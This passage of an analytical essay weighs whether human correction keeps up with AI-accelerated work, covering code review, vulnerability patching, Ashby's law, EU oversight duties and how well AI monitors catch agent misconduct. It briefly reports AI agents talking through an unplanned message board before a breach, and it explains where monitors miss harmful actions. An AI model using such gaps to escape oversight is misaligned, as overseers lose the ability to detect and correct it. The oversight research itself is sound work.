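Even in markets, the first condition covers only sudden errors. Investors overvalued American mortgage securities for years before 2008, and no price limit could have revealed the error. Knight's error showed up in its own account before it was clear to anyone else, so a halt based on share prices alone was a poor substitute for a limit on the firm's orders.

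Some AI systems already meet several of the conditions. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had alerts and the power to stop its agents, but its staff had to interpret the alerts, much as Knight's staff had to interpret a growing position on a screen. Developers could limit how much an agent spends, how many systems it contacts or which permissions it acquires, and have it suspended automatically when it exceeds a limit, before anyone understands its reasons.

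They would, however, need a sensible threshold and someone able to use the pause. When E-mini trading resumed, buyers had a rough idea of what large American companies were worth because they had been trading the same contract at higher prices a few minutes earlier. People who suspend an AI system doing unfamiliar work may have no such reference point, and may need weeks to decide whether it was wrong.

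## Whether faster iteration speeds correction as much as error

Suspending an AI system for weeks while people work out whether it erred is a burdensome way to check it. Programmers can often check their work more easily, since a few minutes of automated tests can show whether a change has broken something. Many programmers believe that working faster makes errors easier to correct.

In his foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a report from a research group at Google Cloud, Gene Kim, who studies software teams, writes that until a little over a decade ago, releasing software could take hundreds of risky manual steps, so firms did it only once a year. Research that Kim worked on in 2013 suggested that several releases a day could be safe, and that reliability seemed to require smaller and far more frequent releases. When a release contains one change and something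 breaks, programmers know where to look. They also learn of the fault while they still remember the work, and undoing a small change disturbs little else. Popper saw similar benefits in small reforms. If AI shortens the cycle again, people may make more errors but correct each one sooner.

Faster iteration works only if checking speeds up as much as making. Kim accepts this condition and compares programmers using AI to someone who has only walked at four miles an hour and now has to drive at 50. He reports that Adidas teams with fast feedback and few dependencies on other systems gained 20 to 30 per cent from AI tools, while teams tied to the company's central business software gained little or nothing. A footnote presents the condition as a law of control theory, but wrongly states that the Nyquist stability criterion requires a controller to run at least twice as fast as the system it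 controls.

### A floor of sixty days

Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for machines with several processors, quantifies how much the slow steps in a job limit its overall speed. If a share p of the job becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast.

Suppose correcting an error takes 90 days, including 60 for steps that people do at their own pace, such as hearing from those affected and agreeing on a remedy. If AI does the other 30 days' work ten times as fast, correction takes 63 days, and speeding up that work further can't bring the total below 60. If errors also arrive ten times as often, then by Little's law the backlog becomes seven times as large (10 × 63/90).

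| Speed-up of the automated steps, and of errors | Days to correct an error | Backlog compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 1 |
| 2-fold | 75 | 1.7 times |
| 10-fold | 63 | 7 times |
| 100-fold | 60.3 | 67 times |

With ten times as many errors, an agency would have to correct each one in nine days to keep its backlog the same size. The automated steps would still take three days, so the human steps would have to shrink from 60 days to six. Ten times as many changes would also leave the backlog unchanged if better initial work made each change about a seventh as likely to contain an error.

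Some human-paced steps are slow only because people are busy. If a case waits 50 days for a judge, who then takes ten days to decide it, the state could shorten the wait by hiring more judges. But if doctors must follow a patient for 60 days to learn whether a drug works, the test will take 60 days however many doctors there are.

### Code that fewer people read

Software is a good place to look for these limits, because AI has sped up the writing of code so much. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counts their pull requests, which are proposed changes that other developers can inspect before they join the main code. By April 2026 the average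 active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Some of that increase may have had other causes, and the paper's main estimate of the part linked to AI is 1.46-fold.

The company also had more developers submitting work, so its reviewers faced a larger rise than these averages suggest.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests across the company | 1 | 3.1 |
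| Developers acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share of pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

On these figures, reviewers commented on roughly two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that received no written human comment about quadrupled. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by routing work around human reviewers, not by getting them to review faster.

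He and colleagues treat their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and AI-written changes did not appear to attract extra bug fixes in the following two weeks. However, the number of reversals per developer rose an estimated 1.4-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Developers also reverse a change only after someone notices a fault, and people were reading less of the code. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss some defects and any gradual loss of maintainability.

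Human review has also declined elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects. About 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI received a formal human review. For developers who operate fleets of AI agents, the rate fell below 30 per cent. Part of that gap predates the agents, since reviewers looked at only about half of these developers' pull requests in early 2024. For AI-assisted work in general, the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower than for other work, but this difference disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor. A few prolific contributors may therefore account for much of it.

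Stages that need human work also limit how much of the new code reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. AI tools raised the number of commits, or recorded changes, by 180 per cent, the number of projects developers worked on by 50 per cent, and the number of releases by only 30 per cent. The paper estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort needed at the next stage, so more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. If the two had equal weight in the model, even unlimited AI output would raise a stage's output by only 26 per cent.

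This bottleneck may have a benefit, because reviewers who delay repairs also delay faults. But if 2.8 times as many commits go into 1.3 times as many releases, each release contains about twice as many commits as before, unless many of the extra ones never reach users. The median pull request at the company He and colleagues studied also grew, from 35 lines to 61. The case for fast iteration depends on smaller changes, but in both studies faster coding seems to have gone with larger ones.

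DORA surveys teams about the stability of their software delivery, which it calls unstable when many releases need immediate repair or when failures force unplanned releases. In 2024 it estimated that every 25 per cent increase in AI adoption went with 7.2 per cent more instability and 1.5 per cent less throughput, which is roughly how fast changes reach users. Among nearly 5,000 respondents in 2025, those who had adopted more AI reported higher throughput but still more instability.

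DORA also tested the claim that teams using AI can repair faults so quickly that instability no longer matters. If so, instability would do less harm where people used more AI. DORA found no evidence of this, and instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout. The survey cannot show that AI caused the instability, because it compares different people's answers from one point in time.

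According to the records of CircleCI (2026), which runs automatic tests for software teams, its customers ran 59 per cent more of these automated workflows on average in September 2025 than a year earlier, although the median team ran only 4 per cent more. Thoughtworks, a consultancy that sponsored CircleCI's report, says that 70.8 per cent of runs on teams' main code succeeded, the lowest rate in five years, and that recovery took 72 minutes on average. Both companies sell help with such problems. Even so, 72 minutes is a very short response delay, at least for the faults that the tests caught.

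DORA's later report on the returns from AI describes an early, temporary fall in productivity as normal, according to @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026). Developers need extra time to check what AI has written, and testing and approval become bottlenecks until firms expand them. A survey by the software company Atlassian shows little sign that the difficulty is passing yet. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68 to 26 per cent in a year, and that engineering leaders said they spent more time than developers did managing and correcting AI's output.

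### Flaws found faster than people can fix them

In computer security, AI speeds up the first stage of correction, which is finding errors. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Project Glasswing, in which its model Claude Mythos Preview searches software for vulnerabilities, or flaws that an attacker could exploit. Much of the software is open source, so anyone may read the code, and small groups of volunteers often maintain it. skybrian (2026), in *Project Glasswing*, quotes Anthropic's figure of 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software by late May, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical in severity.

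Far fewer vulnerabilities had reached the people who could repair them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 projects and knew of 97 repairs, according to the company's count quoted in Openwall (2026). Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) reports the security firm Tuskira's calculation that, over about nine weeks, maintainers received roughly 25 verified vulnerabilities a day and visibly repaired about one and a half. Maintainers typically acknowledged a report within five hours, so the delay came after they knew of the problem. False alarms explain little of the delay, because outside firms confirmed 90.8 per cent of the findings they checked.

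But the 6 per cent repair rate may understate how quickly maintainers work. Anthropic describes an industry convention of waiting 90 days before publishing a vulnerability, to give people time to fix it. If its reports went out evenly over nine weeks, the average one was only about a month old at the time of the count. Maintainers who repaired every flaw in exactly 90 days would not yet have repaired any. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained that something looked "fishy" about the data and that Anthropic would not release the details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

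Better evidence of overload comes from the maintainers. Some asked Anthropic to report vulnerabilities more slowly because they needed more time to design fixes, according to a passage from Anthropic's update quoted on longform.social.

A software patch protects nobody until users install it. Tuskira estimates that three to five months pass between a private report of a flaw and a working patch in a company's systems. Companies commonly test a patch for two to six weeks before installing it, because untested patches can introduce new errors. For example, a stricter check on incoming data can reject data that the software used to accept. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and two US government agencies within a week in November, which they say suggests that the rush to patch was breaking things.

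In June 2026 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, forecast about 66,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities for the year, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). The count passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Some of the earlier rise came from people adding old flaws to the records, so the count overstates how much the workload has grown.

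Some organisations have sped up correction too. Mozilla connected Anthropic's models to its existing testing system, then found and fixed 271 bugs for a single release of its Firefox browser. Canonical, which publishes the Ubuntu version of Linux, moved to a two-week cycle for stable updates, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to install patches. Money and staff can shorten delays in correction, but a volunteer who maintains a small program may not have them.

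Attackers have so far exploited few of the vulnerabilities found with AI. The security company VulnCheck traced 1,061 vulnerabilities from the first half of 2026 to AI-assisted discovery and found confirmed attacks on 14, or 1.3 per cent, about the same proportion as for vulnerabilities in general. Joos (2026) reports in *AI finds plenty of security flaws* that the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack nonetheless fell from 120 days to 80 in a year, and that about 23 per cent of exploited vulnerabilities came under attack on or before the day of disclosure. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), a VulnCheck researcher said that AI was, for now, helping people find vulnerabilities more than exploit them.

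The 80 days can't be compared directly with the three to five months that companies need, because the 80 days start at public disclosure and the companies' months start with a private report. If a vulnerability stays private for three months, companies would install the patch between zero and two months after disclosure, which is usually soon enough. The schedule fails if attackers find the flaw while it is still private and unrepaired. Someone with a similar model could do that, and open models trail the leading ones by only a few months.

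A long backlog is less dangerous if defenders can tell which flaws matter. The June forecast found that the number of flaws needing urgent action had stayed flat while total disclosures surged. It predicted that teams that maintain code would have roughly twice as much work, but that teams that install patches would have a steady workload if they concentrated on flaws that attackers were using or were likely to use soon. Tuskira recommends a similar approach, starting with checking whether the faulty code is running and whether an attacker could reach it. This approach fails if attackers learn to exploit the neglected flaws as easily as AI now finds them.

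### Too many reports and papers to read

AI can slow correction by overloading the channels people use to report errors. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported vulnerabilities because their small security team could not cope with careless and invented reports, some written by AI. Google stopped accepting submissions to its reward programme for open-source software on 1 October 2026 and will reconsider in early 2027, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*. Closing these programmes saves reviewers' time but gives people less reason to report real vulnerabilities.

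Scientific journals and conferences face a similar problem with peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers before publication. ICLR, a leading AI conference, received about 19,500 papers for its 2026 meeting, up from about 11,600 a year earlier. AI conferences were growing quickly before chatbots could write a paper, so AI explains at most part of the increase. Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting machine-written text, estimated in November 2025 that AI had fully written about 21 per cent of the roughly 76,000 reviews but only about 1 per cent of the papers. Its software can misjudge individual texts, but if the estimate is even roughly right, reviewers had handed more of their work to AI than authors had, much as the company in He and colleagues' paper moved code review to machines.

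An AI reviewer may catch a wrong equation or a missing comparison, and some human reviewers are careless. But neither can usually tell from a paper whether the experiment would give the same result again. Other scientists have to repeat the experiment to find out, which can take months even when the paper took an afternoon to write.

### Evidence that already exists, and evidence that takes years

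Some mathematics needs much less human checking. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every logical step. A mathematician still has to confirm that the Lean statement means what the manuscript claims, but does not have to check the whole argument. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Human experts have to check those results, so a model that writes more of them will lengthen the wait.

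Programmers have a similar advantage when they translate a program into another programming language. They can run the old program's tests on the new version as often as they like and see where the two differ. Such tests are weaker than a formal proof because they cover only the cases somebody thought to include and can themselves be wrong, as many in SWE-bench Verified were.

Errors in medicine often can't be detected quickly. In the 1990s many doctors prescribed hormones to women after the menopause, partly because studies of women already taking them suggested that they protected the heart. The Women's Health Initiative, an American trial, randomly assigned 16,608 women to take a combined hormone treatment or a placebo. In 2002, after following them for an average of 5.2 years, investigators stopped this part of the trial because the harms, including extra cases of breast cancer and heart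 disease, outweighed the benefits. AI might have shortened the planning and the analysis. A larger trial might have revealed some of the harms sooner, but not those that take years to develop.

The effects of social policy can take even longer to appear. From 1994, an American experiment called Moving to Opportunity offered some families in very poor neighbourhoods help to move to better-off ones. Early follow-ups found no gain in the adults' earnings. About 20 years after the experiment began, the economists Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz found that children who had moved before the age of 13 were earning about 31 per cent more in their mid-twenties. Officials who judged the policy by its early results would have missed this benefit, and faster analysis could not have helped, because the children had not yet grown up.

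A computer can check code or a proof quickly when it already has all the information needed to tell whether the work is correct. Drugs and housing policies take longer to check because their effects on people have yet to occur. Security patches, code review and peer review fall in between, since much of their delay comes from a shortage of qualified people, and more staff or better tools could shorten it.

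Some faults in a piece of software take much longer to find than others. Suppose a government uses a program to decide who receives disability benefits. Automatic tests can show within minutes that the program applies the written rules correctly, but years of appeals and hardship may pass before anyone can show that the rules exclude people who cannot work. If AI helps the government write and install the program ten times as fast, a bad rule will start harming people sooner, but officials will need just as long to find out.

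## Whether human regulators can match the variety of AI-driven systems

Officials who discover that a benefits program excludes people who cannot work may still be unable to help them if they can only approve or scrap the program. Having too few kinds of response can limit a regulator as much as responding too slowly. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proved a precise version of this in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) and called it the law of requisite variety. Variety here means the number of distinct possibilities, such as the kinds of disturbance that can occur or the kinds of response available.

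### Ashby's table

Ashby begins with a game between D, who stands for the disturbances, and R, the regulator. D picks a row of the table below. R sees the choice and picks a column. The outcome is the letter where the row and column meet, and R wants it to be an a.

| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can always win by answering disturbance 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Without γ, R can still win against 1 and 2, but disturbance 3 leads to b or c. With only α, D alone determines the outcome.

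No letter appears twice in any column, so R can get the same outcome in a new row only by moving to an unused column. Once R has used every column, the next row must add a new outcome. Ashby proves that in any table of this kind, the number of different outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. With nine disturbances and three responses, R therefore cannot get fewer than three different outcomes.

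Some disturbances are more likely than others, so Ashby also stated the law in terms of entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty. Eight equally likely disturbances have an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one. In modern notation, the law becomes

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

H(E), H(D) and H(R) are the uncertainties of the outcome, the disturbance and the response. H(R|D) is the uncertainty about the response that remains once the disturbance is known.

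To prove the law, we can write the joint uncertainty of disturbance and response as either H(D) + H(R|D) or H(R) + H(D|R). For any fixed response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance, as in the table, so H(D|R) is at most H(E|R). The joint uncertainty is therefore at most H(R) + H(E|R), which is the joint uncertainty of response and outcome and cannot exceed H(R) + H(E). So H(D) + H(R|D) is at most H(R) + H(E), and subtracting H(R) from both sides gives the law.

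If a regulator always responds to the same disturbance in the same way, H(R|D) is zero. With 3 bits of disturbance and 1 bit of response, at least 2 bits of uncertainty about the outcome remain, the same as with four equally likely outcomes. If the regulator instead tossed a coin to choose between two responses, it would still have 1 bit of variety, but H(R|D) would also be 1 bit. The two would cancel, leaving at least 3 bits of uncertainty. An agency therefore gains nothing from having many powers if it uses them without regard to what has gone wrong.

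Ashby recognised that his law of requisite variety is related to Shannon's tenth theorem. Under that theorem, a correction channel can remove no more noise from a message than the amount of information it can carry. In regulation, the disturbances are the noise and the regulator is the correction channel, so the information a regulator can carry limits how much disturbance it can counteract.

In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers bring him reports at a combined 576,000 bits a day, and he can dictate orders at 360,000. The reports cover less than 6 per cent of the enemy's variety, and even with perfect intelligence, his orders could counter less than 4 per cent.

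### The argument that human oversight must fail

Companies that run many AI agents seem to be in the general's position. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) argues that the variety of the agents' behaviour multiplies as a company adds agents, tools and autonomy, while the variety a person can handle stays fixed. It concludes that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". Much of the growth in variety comes from interactions between agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs that might affect each other, and a hundred form 4,950.

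They express the condition for real oversight as

V_human × G ≥ V_agents,

where G is the gain from tools that sort, summarise and escalate what the agents do. The condition has to hold at the busiest moment as well as on average, and they would forbid deployment wherever it fails. A company that makes it very easy to release new agents will reach that point sooner, unless it improves oversight at the same time. Telukunta and colleagues call this the zero-touch deployment paradox.

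Their conclusion is plausible for a supervisor who tries to read everything the agents do, but their entropy formula, H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O), does not prove it. The right-hand side measures the information shared by the agents' behaviour, A, and the oversight system, O. Shared information can never exceed H(O), so the formula holds for any pair of variables. It holds even if the supervisor never responds to anything, since both sides are then zero. Ashby's formula does set a limit, because it includes the outcome and assumes that a fixed response leaves disturbances free to affect that outcome.

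### Which differences matter

That assumption often fails, and a regulator can then manage with far fewer responses. Ashby counts only disturbances that threaten to push something essential, such as an animal's body temperature, outside its acceptable range. If a thousand agents each word their letters to customers differently, a supervisor can ignore the differences unless a letter misleads someone.

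Another of his tables has five disturbances, and a single response produces the desired outcome against four of them. A regulator with that response and one other can handle all five. Had no outcome appeared twice in a column, two responses to five disturbances would have left at least three outcomes. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* allows for such cases by subtracting a term K for variety that passive protection absorbs:

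V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K.

Ashby's example of passive protection is a tortoise's shell, which stops many kinds of bite and blow without the tortoise telling them apart. A fencer without armour, by contrast, has to read each thrust and parry it. Limiting an AI agent's permissions can protect a company in the same way as a shell. An agent with no access to the payment system cannot misuse it, even if the agent receives a bad instruction, comes under attack or makes a mistake.

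A large number of possible behaviours also does not necessarily make a system hard to regulate. Ashby describes a water bath that draughts, sunshine and cold objects disturb about 400 times a year. These disturbances can occur in 3 to the power of 400 possible sequences, far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe, but a thermostat with three responses can handle all of them because it corrects each disturbance as it occurs. Long combinations are a problem only when the events interact, so that correcting each one separately does not work.

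Telukunta and colleagues describe a hypothetical case of such interaction. An agent mistakes a harmless login for one made with a stolen password and records this in a shared database. Other agents read the record and start locking accounts, and supervisors receive thousands of tickets that each look plausible. Staff who investigated the tickets one at a time would be overwhelmed. But the tickets have a single cause, and someone who recognised it could correct the record and unlock all the accounts at once. The supervisors already have the response they need, so the difficulty is in diagnosing the cause.

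Ashby's method for searching large systems would help find a faulty agent. Testing half of the remaining candidates at a time finds one faulty agent among a thousand in about ten tests, while checking them individually could take hundreds. The method works only if a group containing the faulty agent shows the fault. If the fault arises when two particular agents interact, putting them in separate groups hides it. Ashby thought regulation would be impossible in a world where everything affected everything else and where, for example, turning a page might change the lights.

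A company can make its own systems easier to regulate by keeping them separate. Dividing a hundred agents into ten isolated groups of ten reduces the number of pairs that can interact from 4,950 to 450. Using fewer agents, or making them all follow a standard procedure, also reduces variety. These measures sacrifice some of the flexibility that made agents attractive, and isolation helps only if the groups stay separate. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents were communicating through a message board that nobody had planned.

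Critics disagree about how much one can learn from Ashby's law. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls it "a limited tautology" and warns that people who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook good ways to design a controller. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, an online notebook about his work, calls it a very simple theorem with profound consequences. Ashby wrote that the law owes nothing to experiment, because it concerns only how one can arrange entries in a table. To apply it to AI agents, a company first has to fill in the table by finding out which kinds of behaviour do harm and what stops each of them. The law cannot supply that information, so it cannot show by itself that human oversight must fail.

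### Responses that come too late, or not at all

In Ashby's game, R gets a turn after every move by D, but a real regulator may miss several turns. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues therefore treat timing as part of variety in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). A thermostat that measures the temperature once a year cannot keep a room comfortable, however powerful the heater. They also note that the Swiss air force worked only office hours in 2014, so Switzerland had to call on the French and Italians when an incident occurred outside those hours.

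A committee that supervises AI may have many legal powers but meet only once a month. By the time it can choose which power to use, a fast-growing harm may be too large for most of them to control. Giving the committee more powers would not shorten this delay.

Chin and colleagues also distinguish between what a system can do, its intrinsic variety, and what it will do, its effective variety. Only effective variety counts towards Ashby's law. If the owner of a powerful heater never lets it run at full power, the room will still get cold in a blizzard. Similarly, Knight Capital's staff could disconnect their trading system but had no procedure for doing so. A list of a regulator's legal powers can therefore greatly overstate its ability to correct errors.

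Counting responses also ignores their size. The complexity scientist Yaneer Bar-Yam has argued that a regulator needs enough variety at every scale on which disturbances occur. Suppose twenty inspectors can each pass or close one local office. If they act independently, they have about a million combinations of responses, which suits twenty unrelated faults. But a fault in software that every office in the country uses calls for a single action that reaches all of them, and the million combinations may not include one.

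Acting together also has a drawback. If twenty inspectors must all make the same choice between two options, the group has only two possible responses. Similarly, an authority that can only withdraw software nationwide is poorly suited to correcting a fault in one office. A society therefore needs some regulators with many small responses and others with a few large ones. The EU AI Act divides the work somewhat like this, with national authorities supervising most AI systems and the European Commission supervising general-purpose models. Thousands of AI reviewers could add many small responses, but they would not give anyone the authority to withdraw a model.

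### The European duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of the temptation to trust it too much, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its decisions and to stop it. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Telukunta and colleagues give August 2026 as the start date for the oversight duty, but the EU has since postponed it along with other high-risk duties.

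They argue that without designed amplification, a human in the loop is merely "a compliance artifact". Article 14 of the Act requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so a company can meet the duty partly by restricting what the system may do. The objection would be strong if the Act required a person to check every decision in detail.

The stop button that Article 14 mentions can deal with any number of different faults if being stopped is an acceptable outcome. In Ashby's table, the button would be a column with the same entry, "stopped", in every row. Stopping may be acceptable for a hiring program that a firm suspends for a week, but not for a program that hospital wards depend on. The button also works only if someone knows when to press it, as Wiener warned.

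Reversing individual decisions takes much more variety, because the overseer has to work out what is wrong with each one. A caseworker who receives 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. She may have full authority to overrule the program and still approve nearly everything. Chin and colleagues describe a similar failure in which someone overseeing a process too complex for them cannot decide what to do and does nothing. The organisation can truthfully report that a person was in charge, even though the failure was predictable from the task and the person's abilities.

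Inspectors could detect this by slipping known errors into the caseworker's queue and counting how many she catches. Telukunta and colleagues similarly recommend running drills in overriding the system and measuring the results. Article 14 sets no minimum success rate. Without such tests, a low rate of overruled decisions could mean that the program is good or that nobody is really checking it.

### Overseers who lose their skill

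An overseer who catches most errors today may catch fewer after years of working with a reliable system. Ashby identified one reason when he described regulators that, like a thermostat, detect a disturbance only through its effect on the outcome. Such a regulator can never be perfect, because the steadier it keeps the outcome, the less information it receives. In practice it allows small errors and uses them to prevent large ones. People who oversee a very reliable AI system see few small errors, so they get little practice at recognising a large one.

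The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in her 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the routine work and leave people to take over when something unusual happens. Those people need more skill than before but no longer get the daily practice that would maintain it.

Recent evidence from medicine suggests that skill can fade quickly. Four endoscopy centres in Poland introduced AI in late 2021 to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. Researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of these procedures before and 22.4 per cent after, although all 19 doctors were experienced. The researchers did not assign procedures at random, so differences in patients or workload may explain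 part of the fall.

In an experiment published in January 2026, the Anthropic researchers Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin randomly assigned 52 mostly junior programmers to work with or without an AI assistant on tasks using a software library that was new to them. In a test afterwards, those who had used the assistant scored 50 per cent on average, compared with 67 per cent for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a reviewer needs most. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who simply let it write the code.

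The experiment measured what people learned in a single session, so it does not show that experienced programmers forget what they know. Neither study followed people whose whole job was to review AI's work. Still, the two studies together make it risky to assume that today's supply of competent reviewers will last. Companies could have reviewers do part of the work themselves, without AI, though this would be somewhat slower. Airlines use simulators to give pilots practice with emergencies they may never meet in flight, and companies could plant errors to give people who oversee AI similar practice.

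### Who regulates the amplifier

People have long built machines to help them regulate more than they could attend to themselves. Ashby imagines twenty men who have to keep two thousand rooms at a constant temperature and humidity. They could not adjust every room by hand as the weather changed, but twenty may be enough if they become mechanics and maintain an air-conditioner in each room. This breaks no law of nature, because each machine gets its information directly from the room rather than through the mechanics.

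The gain can be large when disturbances repeat. In another of his examples, a water bath needs 100 corrections a day, each a choice between warming and cooling, which adds up to 36,500 bits of selection a year. If designing a thermostat takes 1,000 bits, the thermostat supplies about 36 times that much selection in its first year. There is no such gain when a disturbance happens only once, so amplification helps least with new kinds of error.

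The British management theorist Stafford Beer applied these ideas to organisations. As Telukunta and colleagues describe it, managers cope by reducing the variety that reaches them and amplifying their own. Each operating unit contains its own complete regulator, so only exceptional problems go up to headquarters. For severe problems, Beer added an alarm that goes straight to the people in charge, because bad news tends to weaken as it passes through each layer of management.

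AI can amplify people's variety much further. At Anthropic, software picks out for staff about 50 of the roughly 100,000 records flagged each week. They could not keep up without it, but they now depend on it to choose the right 50. Ashby's mechanics have an easier task because a room becomes hot when its air-conditioner fails, whereas nothing may alert anyone when a monitor misses a harmful action.

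Staff can check a monitor without repeating all its work by reading a random sample of the records it discards. If they read 300 in a week and find no missed problems, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the monitor misses problems in fewer than 1 per cent of the records it discards. But 1 per cent of nearly 100,000 is about 1,000 records a week, and a single one might matter. The calculation also assumes that the staff recognise a problem when they see it, which becomes less certain if their skills have faded.

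Ashby's chain of regulators has further levels, such as a doctor who keeps the mechanics healthy. Similarly, a company could use a second AI system to check the first, though both might miss the same things. It could also let the monitor suspend agents by itself, so that it can respond within seconds at any hour. Chin and colleagues point out that giving part of a system more variety also gives it more ways to act against the goals of the whole. A monitor that can stop any agent can disrupt the company's work if it makes a mistake, so the people responsible for the agents will have to oversee the monitor as well.

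## How well AI tools monitor, forecast and support deliberation

An AI monitor is worth overseeing only if it finds enough real problems, early enough, to justify the work it creates. A similar standard applies to other AI tools that might speed up correction. Each tool helps with part of the process of detecting and correcting errors, and people still have to do the rest.

| Tool | Stage it could shorten | Who still has to act |
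|---|---|---|
| Outbreak and patient monitors | Noticing | Health officials and doctors |
| Forecasting systems | Noticing, and choosing a response | Whoever asked for the forecast |
| AI-written notes on social media | Finding what is wrong and drafting a correction | Volunteers who rate the notes |
| AI mediators | Deciding | Participants, and officials who adopt the result |
| Automated alignment researchers | Finding and testing a repair | Developers who write the tests and release the model |

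### Early warnings and false alarms

On 30 December 2019 HealthMap, a program at Boston Children's Hospital that scans online reports for signs of outbreaks, issued an alert about unexplained pneumonia in the Chinese city of Wuhan. ProMED, a network of human disease experts, sent a more detailed warning about half an hour later, and the World Health Organization learned of the cases the next day. But HealthMap rated the event only three out of five for seriousness, its staff took days to recognise the outbreak's importance, and many governments took weeks to act.

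An earlier warning may be less accurate. Google Flu Trends used people's searches to estimate American flu levels one to two weeks before the official figures came out. In the winter of 2012–13, its estimate of doctor visits for flu-like illness was about twice the official one.

Hospitals offer a better measure of time saved. In 2022, researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported on a program that monitored patients for sepsis in five hospitals. It flagged 82 per cent of cases and did much better than Epic's sepsis tool. When staff confirmed an alert within three hours, patients received their first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner than when staff dismissed the alert or reacted later. Staff may have reacted fastest to the most obvious cases, so the program may not account for the whole difference. The lead researcher had founded a company that sells the system.

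Staff confirmed 38 per cent of the sepsis alerts they evaluated. An equally accurate monitor that looks for something much rarer will produce a far lower proportion of real alerts. If 10 of 100,000 records of AI agents' activity contain serious misconduct, a monitor that catches 90 per cent of the bad records and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones will flag 9 bad records and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 per cent of its alerts will be real.

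| Bad records in 100,000 | Real alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 100 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

In the last row, staff who spent 15 minutes on each alert would need about 250 hours to find nine real problems. They might stop reading the alerts, as Knight Capital's staff did with their system's e-mails. The developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate more than a hundredfold for half the alerts to be real.

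A second program could check the alerts before staff see them. If it kept 90 per cent of the real ones and 5 per cent of the false ones, staff would receive about 58 alerts, eight of them real. That is a manageable number, but the calculation assumes that the second program doesn't misclassify the same records as the first.

### Forecasts that match the best human ones

Forecasting can shorten the response delay by letting people prepare before a harm appears. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 finding by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues that superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. On questions like those, better forecasting gives people eight months of extra warning.

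Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70 per cent chance scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

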